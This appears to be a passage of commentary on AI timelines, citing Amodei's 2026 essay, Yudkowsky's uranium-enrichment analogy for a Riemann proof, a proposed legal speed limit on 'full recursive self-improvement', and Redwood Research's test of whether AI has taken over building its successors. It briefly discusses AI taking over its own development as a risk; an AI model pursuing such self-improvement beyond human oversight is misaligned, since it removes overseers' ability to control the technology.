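Anthropic has not announced that powerful AI exists. In June, Amodei still expected it to take another year or two of scaling. By November, he was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI was "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", and he referred to a "sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". The second phrase could mean that these actors can build it now. But he also calls the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", which suggests he doesn't think the journey is over.

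Yudkowsky, who is much more pessimistic than Amodei about the dangers, also treats the Riemann proof as a sign of what is coming. He compared it to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. That uranium is not immediately deadly, because weapons need about 90 percent, but the same process could soon enrich it to that level. He worries that methods that work for mathematics will work for anything that can be tested, including improvements to AI itself.

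One of the laws Amodei has proposed is a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI would take over the work of building its successors. The proposal suggests he thinks this has not happened yet. Redwood Research's main test for powerful AI is whether AI has taken over that work, so the law, if it succeeded, could delay the technology that Amodei predicted.
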